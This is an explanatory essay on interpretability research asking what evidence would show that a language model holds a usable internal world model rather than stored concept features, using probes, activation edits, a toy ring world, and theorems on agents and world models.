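# What evidence would distinguish stored concept features from a usable internal model

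## Concept features and internal models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network as well as its answers. They have repeatedly found internal patterns, usually called features, that go with particular concepts, such as a city, a square on a game board, or a request the network should refuse. Whether a network also combines its features into a working model of some part of the world is a separate and more contested question.

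If researchers find a pattern for France in a language model, a network that continues text, several claims about it could be true, some much stronger than others. The pattern might simply be strong whenever the word "France" appears. It might also help produce the output "Paris" after "The capital of France is". It might serve as a common starting point for any question about France, such as its language, currency or continent. And the network might be able to work out what would follow if France had a different capital. If the capital moved to Lyon, the ministries and foreign embassies would presumably follow, while the currency would remain the euro and the Eiffel Tower would still stand in Paris. A pattern for France is not enough to get all that right. Something in the network also has to connect the capital to the location of the government, but not to the location of the Eiffel Tower.

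*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), a study of the side effects of editing facts in language models, lists the fact that France's capital is Paris as affecting 258 other facts. This count shows that the facts are entangled inside the network, but it doesn't show whether changing the capital would change the right facts in the right way.

### Activations, directions and features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list that the network computes for one token at one layer. It is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, often several thousand.

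Each token position also carries a running list, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ in two steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream. The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms information at a single position, often by retrieving a fact. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial list of numbers and everything the layers so far have written. An early layer can therefore write something about France once, and several later layers can read it.

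The simplest hypothesis is that a network stores a concept as a direction in this space. The dot product of the activation and that direction then measures how strongly the concept is present. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose activations had only three numbers and the direction for France were (0.6, 0.8, 0). A sentence about French elections might produce the activation (3, 4, 1), which gives a dot product of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5. A sentence about bicycle repair might produce (0.4, −0.3, 2), which gives 0.24 − 0.24 + 0 = 0.

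*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim, that all features are linear directions, "almost certainly false" for transformers, though many features are approximately linear over a useful range. Finding one direction for a concept also doesn't show that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also encode refusal in other places and other shapes. Barez and colleagues also reserve the word "feature" for structures that influence behaviour. Much of the literature uses it more loosely, for any direction that is strongly present when the concept is at issue. Under the looser definition, whether the network does anything with a feature remains an open question.

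Networks also seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, so any further directions must overlap with some of these. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this overlapping storage, called superposition, in small trained networks, but left open how far the result applies to real ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Three directions of length 1, labelled France, China and Japan, lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only France is present, with strength 2, the readings along the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and a network that sets negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If France and China are both present with strength 2, each reads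 as only 1, because each lowers the other's reading by 1. If all three are equally present, they cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore works as long as few of the overlapping concepts occur together.

To pull overlapping directions apart, researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that rebuilds each activation $h$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. In its standard form, training minimises

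$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation, $z$ is the list of weights, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on their total size, which drives most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a dictionary entry is most active and give it a label, such as "France".

The label on an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a guess, and the dictionary has known faults. According to Barez and colleagues, between 10 and 50 percent of the entries in a poorly tuned sparse autoencoder may almost never activate, and several entries may encode one concept. A specific entry can also absorb a general one, so an entry for France might not activate on sentences about Paris. More worryingly, Shi and colleagues report in their survey that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close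 to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An entry labelled "France" is therefore little more than a reason to run further tests.

### Reading and editing activations

To use a probe, researchers first choose a concept, such as France. They collect activations from sentences that concern France and from sentences that do not, and train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier also succeeds on new sentences, the information is decodable. A poor score from a simple probe does not show that the concept is missing. For example, Shi and colleagues describe two rare features that share a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions. A linear probe can account for at most half the variance of either, but a decoder with one nonlinear step recovers both almost perfectly.

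Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the information the probe reads. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary by the AI company Anthropic of a study of its Claude models, compares such unused information to a scoreboard that tracks a game without affecting it. Researchers can test for this by editing an activation partway through the computation and seeing what changes downstream.

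Three edits recur in the literature, and the activation (3, 4, 1) from the French elections can illustrate them all.

- Steering adds a multiple of a direction. Adding twice the France direction gives (4.2, 5.6, 1) and raises the reading for France from 5 to 7.
- Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction. It leaves (0, 0, 1), and the reading for France falls to zero.
- A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts. If the direction for China is (0.8, −0.6, 0), the activation starts with 5 units of France and none of China, and the swap turns it into (4, −3, 1), which has 5 units of China and none of France.

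Real directions overlap, so a real swap requires first solving for how much of each concept is present. In all three cases, everything outside the chosen directions (here, the final 1) is unchanged.

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction based on how an activation affects, on average, the chance that the model will produce that word now or later. The researchers used these directions to swap France for China across a band of middle layers, making the same edit for every prompt. When asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, the model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the network kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit should have changed at most one answer.

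France is a favourable case. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept had been only weakly present along its direction. Barez and colleagues caution that steering can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected output through a pathway that the network does not normally use, and the same caution applies to edits like this swap.

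### What an internal model adds

Even if the result for France holds up completely, the network might contain only separate tables of capitals, languages, continents and currencies, with the pattern for France selecting a row in each. Replacing that pattern with the one for China would make every table return China's entry. But if France's capital moved to Lyon, nothing in those tables would indicate that the embassies would move there too.

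An internal model has more parts than a stored concept feature. It represents several states that the domain could be in, such as France with Paris as its capital and France with Lyon as its capital. It also represents relations, for instance that a government normally sits in the capital. It has a rule that gives the next state after a change, and computations that use the resulting state to produce an answer or an action. These parts are easier to tell apart in a board game, where the position, the layout of the squares and the rules for moving are exactly known. That is one reason much of the evidence comes from networks trained on games such as Othello.

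The idea of an internal model is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that animals and people carry a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of their own possible actions, which lets them test alternatives before acting. He described prediction as three steps: translating outside events into symbols, inferring other symbols from them, and translating the result back into events. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combined oscillations of different frequencies into a curve of the water level. It counted as a model, though it looked nothing like a tide, because it had the same "relation-structure", meaning that it worked in the same way in the respects that mattered.

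By this standard, a network's internal model of France does not have to resemble a map. A direction for France supplies part of the first step, translation into symbols, and the swap experiment shows that the symbol is connected to the final step. The moved capital tests the inference between those two steps.

### Surface statistics or a model of the world

Public argument has tended towards two extremes. In the essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that a network trained to predict the next word "is learning a world model". Mitchell contrasts this view with that of researchers such as Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun, who attribute these systems' success to approximate retrieval from their training data. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained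 only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The surface statistics of text already contain some information about the world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that simple counts of which words occur together hold a rough linear layout of relations such as the one between a country and its capital. A network that only copied those counts would have a usable direction leading from France to Paris. Geographic structure in a network can therefore be real even if it came from surface statistics, and its presence doesn't prove that the network computed it. Good performance doesn't settle the matter either, since a look-up table could predict every board in tic-tac-toe without containing a model of the game in the paper's sense.

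No model of the world is complete, so completeness can't be the test of whether a system has one. Craik observed that every working model breaks down somewhere because it differs from the thing it models. It is more useful to ask which questions a model can be used to answer, and Mitchell reports a scale of this kind from Jacob Andreas of MIT. A look-up table returns only stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show both. Only a simulator can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Recalling that Paris is the capital of France requires only a look-up table. Working out that embassies would move to Lyon if the capital did requires something closer to a simulator, even if it covers only a small part of politics.

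Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a middle position, "bags of heuristics", in which a network has many separate rules of thumb, some of which may contradict one another. Such a network could pass every ordinary quiz about France and still, after the capital's move to Lyon, put the president in one city and the president's office in another. The same network might have a coherent model of a board game but only rules of thumb for geography, so judging the network as a whole would be uninformative.

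### Is it there, is it used, is it reusable?

Three questions about a given representation are easier to test. The first is whether it exists, and probes and sparse autoencoders provide evidence for this.

Interventions can test whether a network uses a concept it represents, and the answer can change with the task. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model read a Spanish passage, and the concept "Spanish" was readable in its activations whatever the researchers asked it to do. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the activations changed the language the model named, and changed its example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*,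 Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the response there, and inert if it does not, even when a probe can read it.

The remaining question is whether the representation is reusable. Lepori and colleagues call a representation flexibly deployable if it can be used in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. The France swap is evidence of reuse across several questions, but all of them concern facts that the network could have seen many times in training. The Lyon case would be a harder test. A prompt would state that the capital has moved to Lyon and then ask where a new ambassador should look for a house, without using the word "capital" again. To answer correctly, the network would have to apply the relation between capitals and governments to a situation that its training data never described as real.

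## Definitions and theorems about having and using a model

Whether a network that handles the move to Lyon has an internal model depends partly on the definition. The usual term is "world model", whose meaning *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls "surprisingly ambiguous". Researchers use it for systems that predict the effects of actions, for video generators and for learned simulators. In interpretability it often means something weaker, a readable representation of the current state of things. Li and colleagues defined this weaker notion precisely and added conditions that rule out several kinds of false positive.

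### A definition for states

Li and colleagues start with a world $W$, for example a living room with a robot vacuum cleaner in it. An observation function $\alpha$, here a camera, turns the state of the room into input data $X$. The network $f$ turns the input into an output $Y$, here commands to the motors. Cutting the network at some layer splits $f$ into two halves, with the activations $Z$ between them:

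$$W \xrightarrow{\;\alpha\;} X \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} Z \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} Y$$

The model $M$ is a much simpler description of the world, such as the robot's location on a floor plan. There are two ways to get from the room to the floor plan. A person could look at the room and mark the robot's location on the plan, which is the function $\varphi_1$. Or a researcher could take the camera image, run the first half of the network on it, and apply a simple function $g$, usually a linear probe, to the activations. The activations contain a model of the world if both ways give the same answer:

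$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

The small circles mean that the functions apply in order from right to left. In practice, the two sides need only agree approximately. Both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ must be simple, because a complex enough $g$ could find the robot in the raw camera image by itself, and its success would then be little evidence about the network.

A toy example illustrates the definition. A robot moves around a ring of four tiles, numbered 0 to 3 clockwise. It starts on tile 0, and each move is +1 (clockwise) or −1 (anticlockwise), so +1 from tile 3 leads back to tile 0. Tiles 0 and 1 are red, and tiles 2 and 3 are blue. A network receives the list of moves and outputs the colour of the robot's final tile.

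Suppose the network represents the tiles as four points on a circle: (1, 0) for tile 0, (0, 1) for tile 1, (−1, 0) for tile 2 and (0, −1) for tile 3. It stores the current tile's pair twice, as $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, so when the robot is on tile 1, the activation is (0, 1, 0, 1). The second half of the network ignores $Z_1$. It adds the two numbers in $Z_2$ and outputs red if the sum is positive and blue if it is negative.

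A probe that reads $Z_1$ names the right tile for every possible list of moves, so the activations satisfy the basic definition perfectly.

### Learned, emergent and causal

Li and colleagues call a model *learned* if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. The ring world meets this condition. After three moves, the robot is on tile 3 if none or two of them were anticlockwise, and on tile 1 if one or all three were. Changing a given move from clockwise (+1) to anticlockwise (−1) therefore changes the final tile from 3 to 1 in some cases and from 1 to 3 in others. The same change always shifts a weighted sum of the moves in the same direction, so no linear probe on the input can find the tile.

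Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens, which implies that a long enough run of single-number readings from a smooth dynamical system usually contains a distorted but complete picture of the system. A network trained on such readings might therefore seem to have reconstructed the hidden system when the reconstruction was already in its input.

A model is *emergent* if no simple function can recover it from the output. The ring world meets this condition too, because two tiles share each colour, so the colour doesn't reveal the tile. If the task had been to name the tile, finding the tile number inside the network would be no surprise.

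Neither condition concerns whether the second half of the network uses the model. For that, Li and colleagues add a function $h$ that picks out some aspect of the output and a function $\varphi_2$ that computes the same aspect from the model. The model is *causal* if

$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Researchers found a single neuron in the network that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing the neuron at one made the network write positive reviews, and fixing it at zero made it write negative ones. In this example, $h$ is a human reader's judgement of the mood of the text. The neuron doesn't determine which character comes next, so the model is causal but not *causally complete*. Causal completeness would require $f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$, meaning that the model determines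 the entire output. Li and colleagues think completeness is realistic for small networks that do modular arithmetic but unlikely for ChatGPT.

In the ring world, the causal equation appears to hold even for the unused copy. The two copies agree on every input, so computing the colour from $Z_1$ always gives the network's actual output. The difference shows only when a researcher makes the copies disagree:

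| Robot on tile 1 | Activation | Tile read from $Z_1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | red |
| $Z_1$ set to tile 3 | (0, −1, 0, 1) | 3 | red |
| $Z_2$ set to tile 3 | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 | blue |

Editing $Z_1$ has no effect on the output, while editing $Z_2$ changes the output but leaves the probe's reading at tile 1. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing the causal equation on activations that no ordinary input produces. Training the probe on all four numbers wouldn't help, because any weighted average of the two copies fits the data equally well.

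Finally, a model can be *local*, meaning its equations hold only for some states of the world. For example, a language model might track the state of a small laboratory scene while processing text about it, but have no comparable model for other text. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most researchers can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

Some researchers use a weaker definition. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) counts a language model as having a world model if a linear probe can recover the fixed layout of a small world from the model's activations. The unused $Z_1$ would meet this definition.

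### Adding actions

Li and colleagues deliberately leave actions to future work, so their definition covers the state of the world but not how it changes. It describes a map on the scale from look-up table to simulator that Jacob Andreas proposed in 2024. Such a map would show where the robot is on the ring but not where its next move will take it.

We could test the missing requirement by setting the network's internal state to $s$, giving it an action $a$, and checking whether its new state is the one given by the transition rule. In the ring world, the rule is $T(s, a) = s + a$ modulo 4. With four tiles and two moves, there are eight cases to check.

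Two networks could give the same output for every list of moves and still differ on this test. An *updating* network stores the current tile and computes the next one from it. For a clockwise move, it rotates the stored point a quarter turn around the circle, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. A *recomputing* network works out the tile from the full list of moves every time. Suppose the robot has made one clockwise move and is on tile 1. A researcher sets the stored tile to 3 and then feeds in another clockwise move (+1). Under the rule, the next tile is 0, which is red, and the updating network outputs red. The edit doesn't affect the recomputing network's output, which is blue for tile 2 because the list contains two clockwise moves.

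Both networks would have passed the causal test, since in both an edit just before the output changes the colour. Recomputation is possible in transformers because they have access to all the earlier tokens. A network that fails the transition test may still apply the rule somewhere else, so a failure is evidence only against the representation that the researcher edited. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports a test of this form on a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. For 76.6 percent of streets, the correct next intersection was the one whose feature grew most.

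### Used for what?

In Lepori and colleagues' terms, the unused copy in the ring world is inert. But their definition is relative to a context, which matters when interpreting a failed edit. Suppose the same network also uses $Z_1$ to answer a second question, "Which tile is opposite the robot?" Then $Z_1$ is inert for the colour question but deployable for the opposite-tile question. A researcher who tried only the colour task would wrongly conclude that the network never uses $Z_1$.

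Flexible deployability, or reuse outside the original context, is harder to establish. If a model stored a separate copy of the tile for each question, with each copy connected to one answer, it would pass an editing test on every question even though no single copy was reusable. Lepori and colleagues found that open-weight language models built up representations from a prompt but largely did not use them in the new tasks that followed.

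Philosophers have long worked on a related question, which is when a structure inside a system represents a structure outside it. One proposal is that the two must be isomorphic, meaning that a mapping between them preserves relations, so that neighbouring places correspond to, say, neighbouring points. But isomorphisms are too easy to find for this to be enough. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in 2014 that an isomorphism counts only if the system can exploit it. Williams (2025) retells an example from Shea in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Neurons differ slightly in colour, and some mapping will match those differences to relations between objects in a person's surroundings. The differences still don't represent anything, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons.

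Williams divides exploitation into two requirements. Later processing must be sensitive to the *relations* between the internal states (causal sensitivity), and the system's success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the outside structure (success relevance). In the ring world, the relevant relation is the circular order of the four points, which matches the order of the tiles. If the network only looks up a colour for each point, this order is irrelevant, and any four distinct points would do. The updating network does depend on the order. If the points for tiles 1 and 2 are exchanged and the quarter turn stays the same, three of the four clockwise moves come out wrong.

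For language models, Williams cites Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that adding a single vector at certain layers turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing". The edit had no effect in 37 percent of cases, but it suggests that some language models compute with the relation between a country and its capital. Success relevance is harder to establish because it depends on the model's task. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people hadn't heard, "Warsaw" would be a wrong answer about Poland but still the right prediction of what people write. Williams argues that training determines which kind of success counts. Next-word prediction rewards matching the text, whereas later training on human ratings can reward true answers. An internal map of European capitals might therefore represent Europe itself or only how people write about it.

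### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers often call edits to activations counterfactual because an edit shows what the network would have output if its internal state had been different. The word also describes reasoning about what would follow if the world were different. A successful edit is not evidence that the network reasons this way. For example, warming a thermostat's sensor by hand turns off the heating, although the thermostat does no reasoning about a warmer room.

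In the ring world, a counterfactual question would be "The robot made one clockwise move. What colour would it be on if it had gone anticlockwise?" The answer is blue, the colour of tile 3. Setting $Z_2$ to tile 3 also produces "blue", but in that case the researcher worked out which tile the alternative move leads to, and the network only looked up that tile's colour. To answer the question by itself, a network would have to reverse the move, apply the other one, and keep track of the robot's actual position on tile 1.

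A correct answer to a hypothetical question isn't conclusive, since a language model may have seen similar questions in training. The best evidence would combine the answer with a test of the network's internal state. A researcher would ask the question, find the state the network computed for the imagined case, edit it, and check whether the answer changes while statements about the actual case stay the same.

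### Does competence guarantee a model?

A system that is good enough at its tasks may have to contain a model, in which case we could tell that it has one without inspecting its internals. An early version of this idea is the "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often summarise as saying that any good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, object that the theorem itself shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that such a function could be trivial.

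Richens and Everitt proved a theorem about an agent that makes a decision from partial observations. It assumes that the decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment on which the payoff depends, and that the best decision changes when the environment does. The agent must also decide well under a very large set of known changes to the environment. For almost all such problems, one can work out from the agent's decisions the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the payoff. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible payoff, the recovered probabilities have an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing.

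The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The theorem requires this competence under interventions on every variable, which is far more than any ordinary test of a doctor or a network would establish.

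Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned to agents that act over many steps. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, whose rules don't change and whose state the agent can fully observe. The agent can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, including goals that offer alternatives, and its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then estimate the probability $P$ that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

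$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.7 and a perfect agent, this bound is about 0.20 when $n = 11$ and 0.06 when $n = 101$. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate still lets us estimate the probability to within 0.09 when $n = 101$.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose the ring's floor is slippery, so that a clockwise move from tile 0 succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The agent must attempt the move ten times and can aim for either at most $r$ successes or more than $r$, declaring its choice through its first action. For $r = 6$, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35, so a perfect agent aims for more than six. For $r = 7$, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it aims for at most seven. Since the agent's choice switches at $r = 7$, we can estimate the success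 probability as 7/10.

This result depends on the agent looking ahead. Richens and colleagues also proved that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Even a perfect transition function leaves some counterfactual questions open. It does not determine whether the robot, having slipped while moving clockwise, would also have slipped moving anticlockwise. The answer depends on whether the cause was a wet tile or a fault that affects only clockwise moves, and the same probabilities fit both.

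Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe the whole state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The extension also shows that the proof only requires the agent to judge which alternative is more likely. The goals have no time limit, so after the first action, an agent that moves at random does as well as any other. Cifuentes adds that if the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities.

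None of this shows where in a network the model is or what form it takes. Richens and colleagues say they proved that a model exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses it to plan. The agent could be just a lookup table, like Li and colleagues' tic-tac-toe program, which looks up every board. We could recover the 0.7 from a table that listed the right choice for each goal on the slippery ring as readily as from any other agent. The proof uses only about $n$ goals for each transition, so the table could be short. It would contain a model of the ring in Richens and colleagues' sense, although it would have no state to edit and no rule to apply.

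Tables become implausible for truly general agents. Cifuentes counts on the order of $2^{160}$ (roughly $10^{48}$) goals with ten steps and two alternatives in the ring world. An agent that handles all of them must generate its choices from something far more compact than a list. This is a good reason to expect structure inside such an agent, but that structure could be spread across the network in a form that no simple probe can read.

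Richens and colleagues argue that expecting sensible behaviour after an edit already assumes a causal model, so using that behaviour as evidence of one risks circularity. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who takes the sensible behaviour for granted. But an editing experiment can fail, as the one on $Z_1$ does, so the researcher learns something when one succeeds.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, come closer to the question of form by asking when training would favour a shared internal representation over a separate solution for each task. In their setting, hidden variables generate the data, and a network learns the world model if its representation recovers those variables up to a simple transformation. Good performance doesn't guarantee this, because many scrambled versions of the variables fit the data equally well. They therefore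 assume that training prefers simple functions. They write all the variables as strings of +1s and −1s and measure complexity by degree, the largest number of inputs that the function multiplies together. Whether the ring's robot is on tile 1 or tile 3 after three moves depends on the product of all three moves, so that function has degree 3.

Suppose there are four hidden variables, each a product of three inputs, and each task asks for a weighted sum of the four. Solving one task directly has a complexity of 3, while computing all four variables first has a complexity of 12, plus 1 for the task. Zhang and colleagues proved that the direct solution is never more complex for a single task. For ten tasks, however, the direct solutions have a total complexity of 30, and the shared representation has 12 + 10 = 22. A variety of tasks therefore favours a shared representation, though not necessarily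 the right one. If the tasks are a uniform sample of all possible functions, every representation that keeps the necessary information gives the same total complexity on average. If simple functions of the hidden variables are even slightly more common, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the representation with the lowest total complexity recovers each hidden variable exactly, except for its order and sign.

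This is the most direct theoretical support for expecting readable features in a network trained on many tasks. It depends on training finding the simplest solution, and on the same functions being simple for the network's architecture as in the world. Zhang and colleagues proved that with a mismatched architecture, the representation that is simplest for the network can be a complicated scramble of the hidden variables. Their hidden variables also don't evolve over time, so a network could recover all of them and still lack a transition rule.

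## What probes show

Theory gives some reason to expect readable features in a network trained on many tasks, and researchers usually look for them with probes. In the ring world, a probe read the robot's tile perfectly from a copy that the network never used. We knew the copy was unused only because we could inspect the whole network. In a real network, the interpretation of a good probe score depends on the controls used with it.

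For a yes-or-no concept, a probe is a classifier. For a quantity such as a city's latitude, it is a regression. Researchers run each city's name through the network, record the activation at one layer, and stack the activations as the rows of a matrix $A$. With the true latitudes in a list $Y$, they choose the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term adds up the errors. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training cities. Researchers then test the probe on new cities. The usual score, R², is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average. Suppose three test cities lie at latitudes 10, 30 and 50, and the probe predicts 15, 30 and 45. Its squared errors add up to 50, while guessing the average of 30 every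 time gives 800, so R² is 1 − 50/800, or about 0.94. A probe scores 0 if it does no better than guessing the average, and below 0 if it does worse.

A good probe score can be misleading because the probe may have learned the task by itself, the input may already have held the answer in a form the probe could read, or the network may not use the information the probe finds.

### Control tasks

Suppose a probe receives activations from sentences that mention cities, and names the right continent 95 percent of the time. If the same cities appear in the training and test sentences, the probe might simply have memorised a continent for each one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Give every city a random continent, the same one wherever the city appears, and train an identical probe on these false labels. If Paris is now in Oceania,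 the probe has to recognise Paris and memorise the label. They define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If the probe gets 90 percent of the random labels right, its selectivity is 5 points. A probe that memorises this well could have reached 95 percent on the real task even if the network had no representation of continents. If it gets only 55 percent right, selectivity is 40 points, and memorising is a poor explanation of the real score. Barez and colleagues say in their survey that low selectivity means we can't tell whether the network has the concept.

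Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly anything. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

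The control is imperfect because success on random labels may not come from the probe alone. Random labels still depend on which word is present, and the network represents that too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this problem after testing a method that prompts the language model for the answer instead of training a separate classifier. The method got 74 percent of random tags right, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

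It therefore makes sense to design the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Transplants of earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their shuffled counterparts. The paper tested two language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaMA 3.1 8B. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the average margin was about 0.26 for the Qwen model and 0.28 for the LLaMA model.

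Testing the probe on cities outside its training set also guards against memorising. But a new French city may still resemble the French cities in that set, so the probe can place it roughly correctly by detecting that it is in France, without any information about where in France it is.

### Raw inputs and random networks

Researchers can train the same probe on the raw input to check whether the network helped make the information readable. This is a practical test of whether a representation is learned in Li and colleagues' sense. Researchers can also train the probe on a network of the same design with random weights, which shows how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the architecture alone.

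Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied both baselines to IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Atari games. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang recorded activations for 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, and took the true positions and scores from the game's memory. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Linear probes at the best layer gave these R² scores:

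| Source of the probe's data | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Random network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe recovers the paddle and the game score from the pixels as well as it does from the trained network, so those results are no evidence of learning, even though they would look the most impressive without the baselines. The ball's position is better evidence, because the probe can't recover it from the pixels or the random network.

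In IRIS, most of the information about the ball's horizontal position is available before the transformer. A probe on the component that compresses single frames gives an R² of 0.83, and the transformer adds only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the compressor handles positions and the transformer handles motion. That may be right, but a probe for the ball's position in one frame can't confirm it. The probe found part of the state but did not test the transition rule.

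Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the directions the probes found. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. This is weaker evidence that IRIS uses these directions than it sounds, because Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. A larger push in an arbitrary direction would probably also change the predictions more.

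### Maps of space and time

With text, it is harder to say what the raw input already contains. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map of the world inside Llama-2, Meta's family of language models. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, places in the United States and New York City, historical figures, and works of art and entertainment, along with news headlines. They ran each name or headline through the model, took the activation at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude for the places and dates for everything else.

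For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² was 0.91 for world places, 0.86 for the United States, 0.36 for New York City, and 0.84 for the year a historical figure died. Nonlinear probes did little better. Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving the name also made little difference, so the information seems to be there whether or not the model is asked for it.

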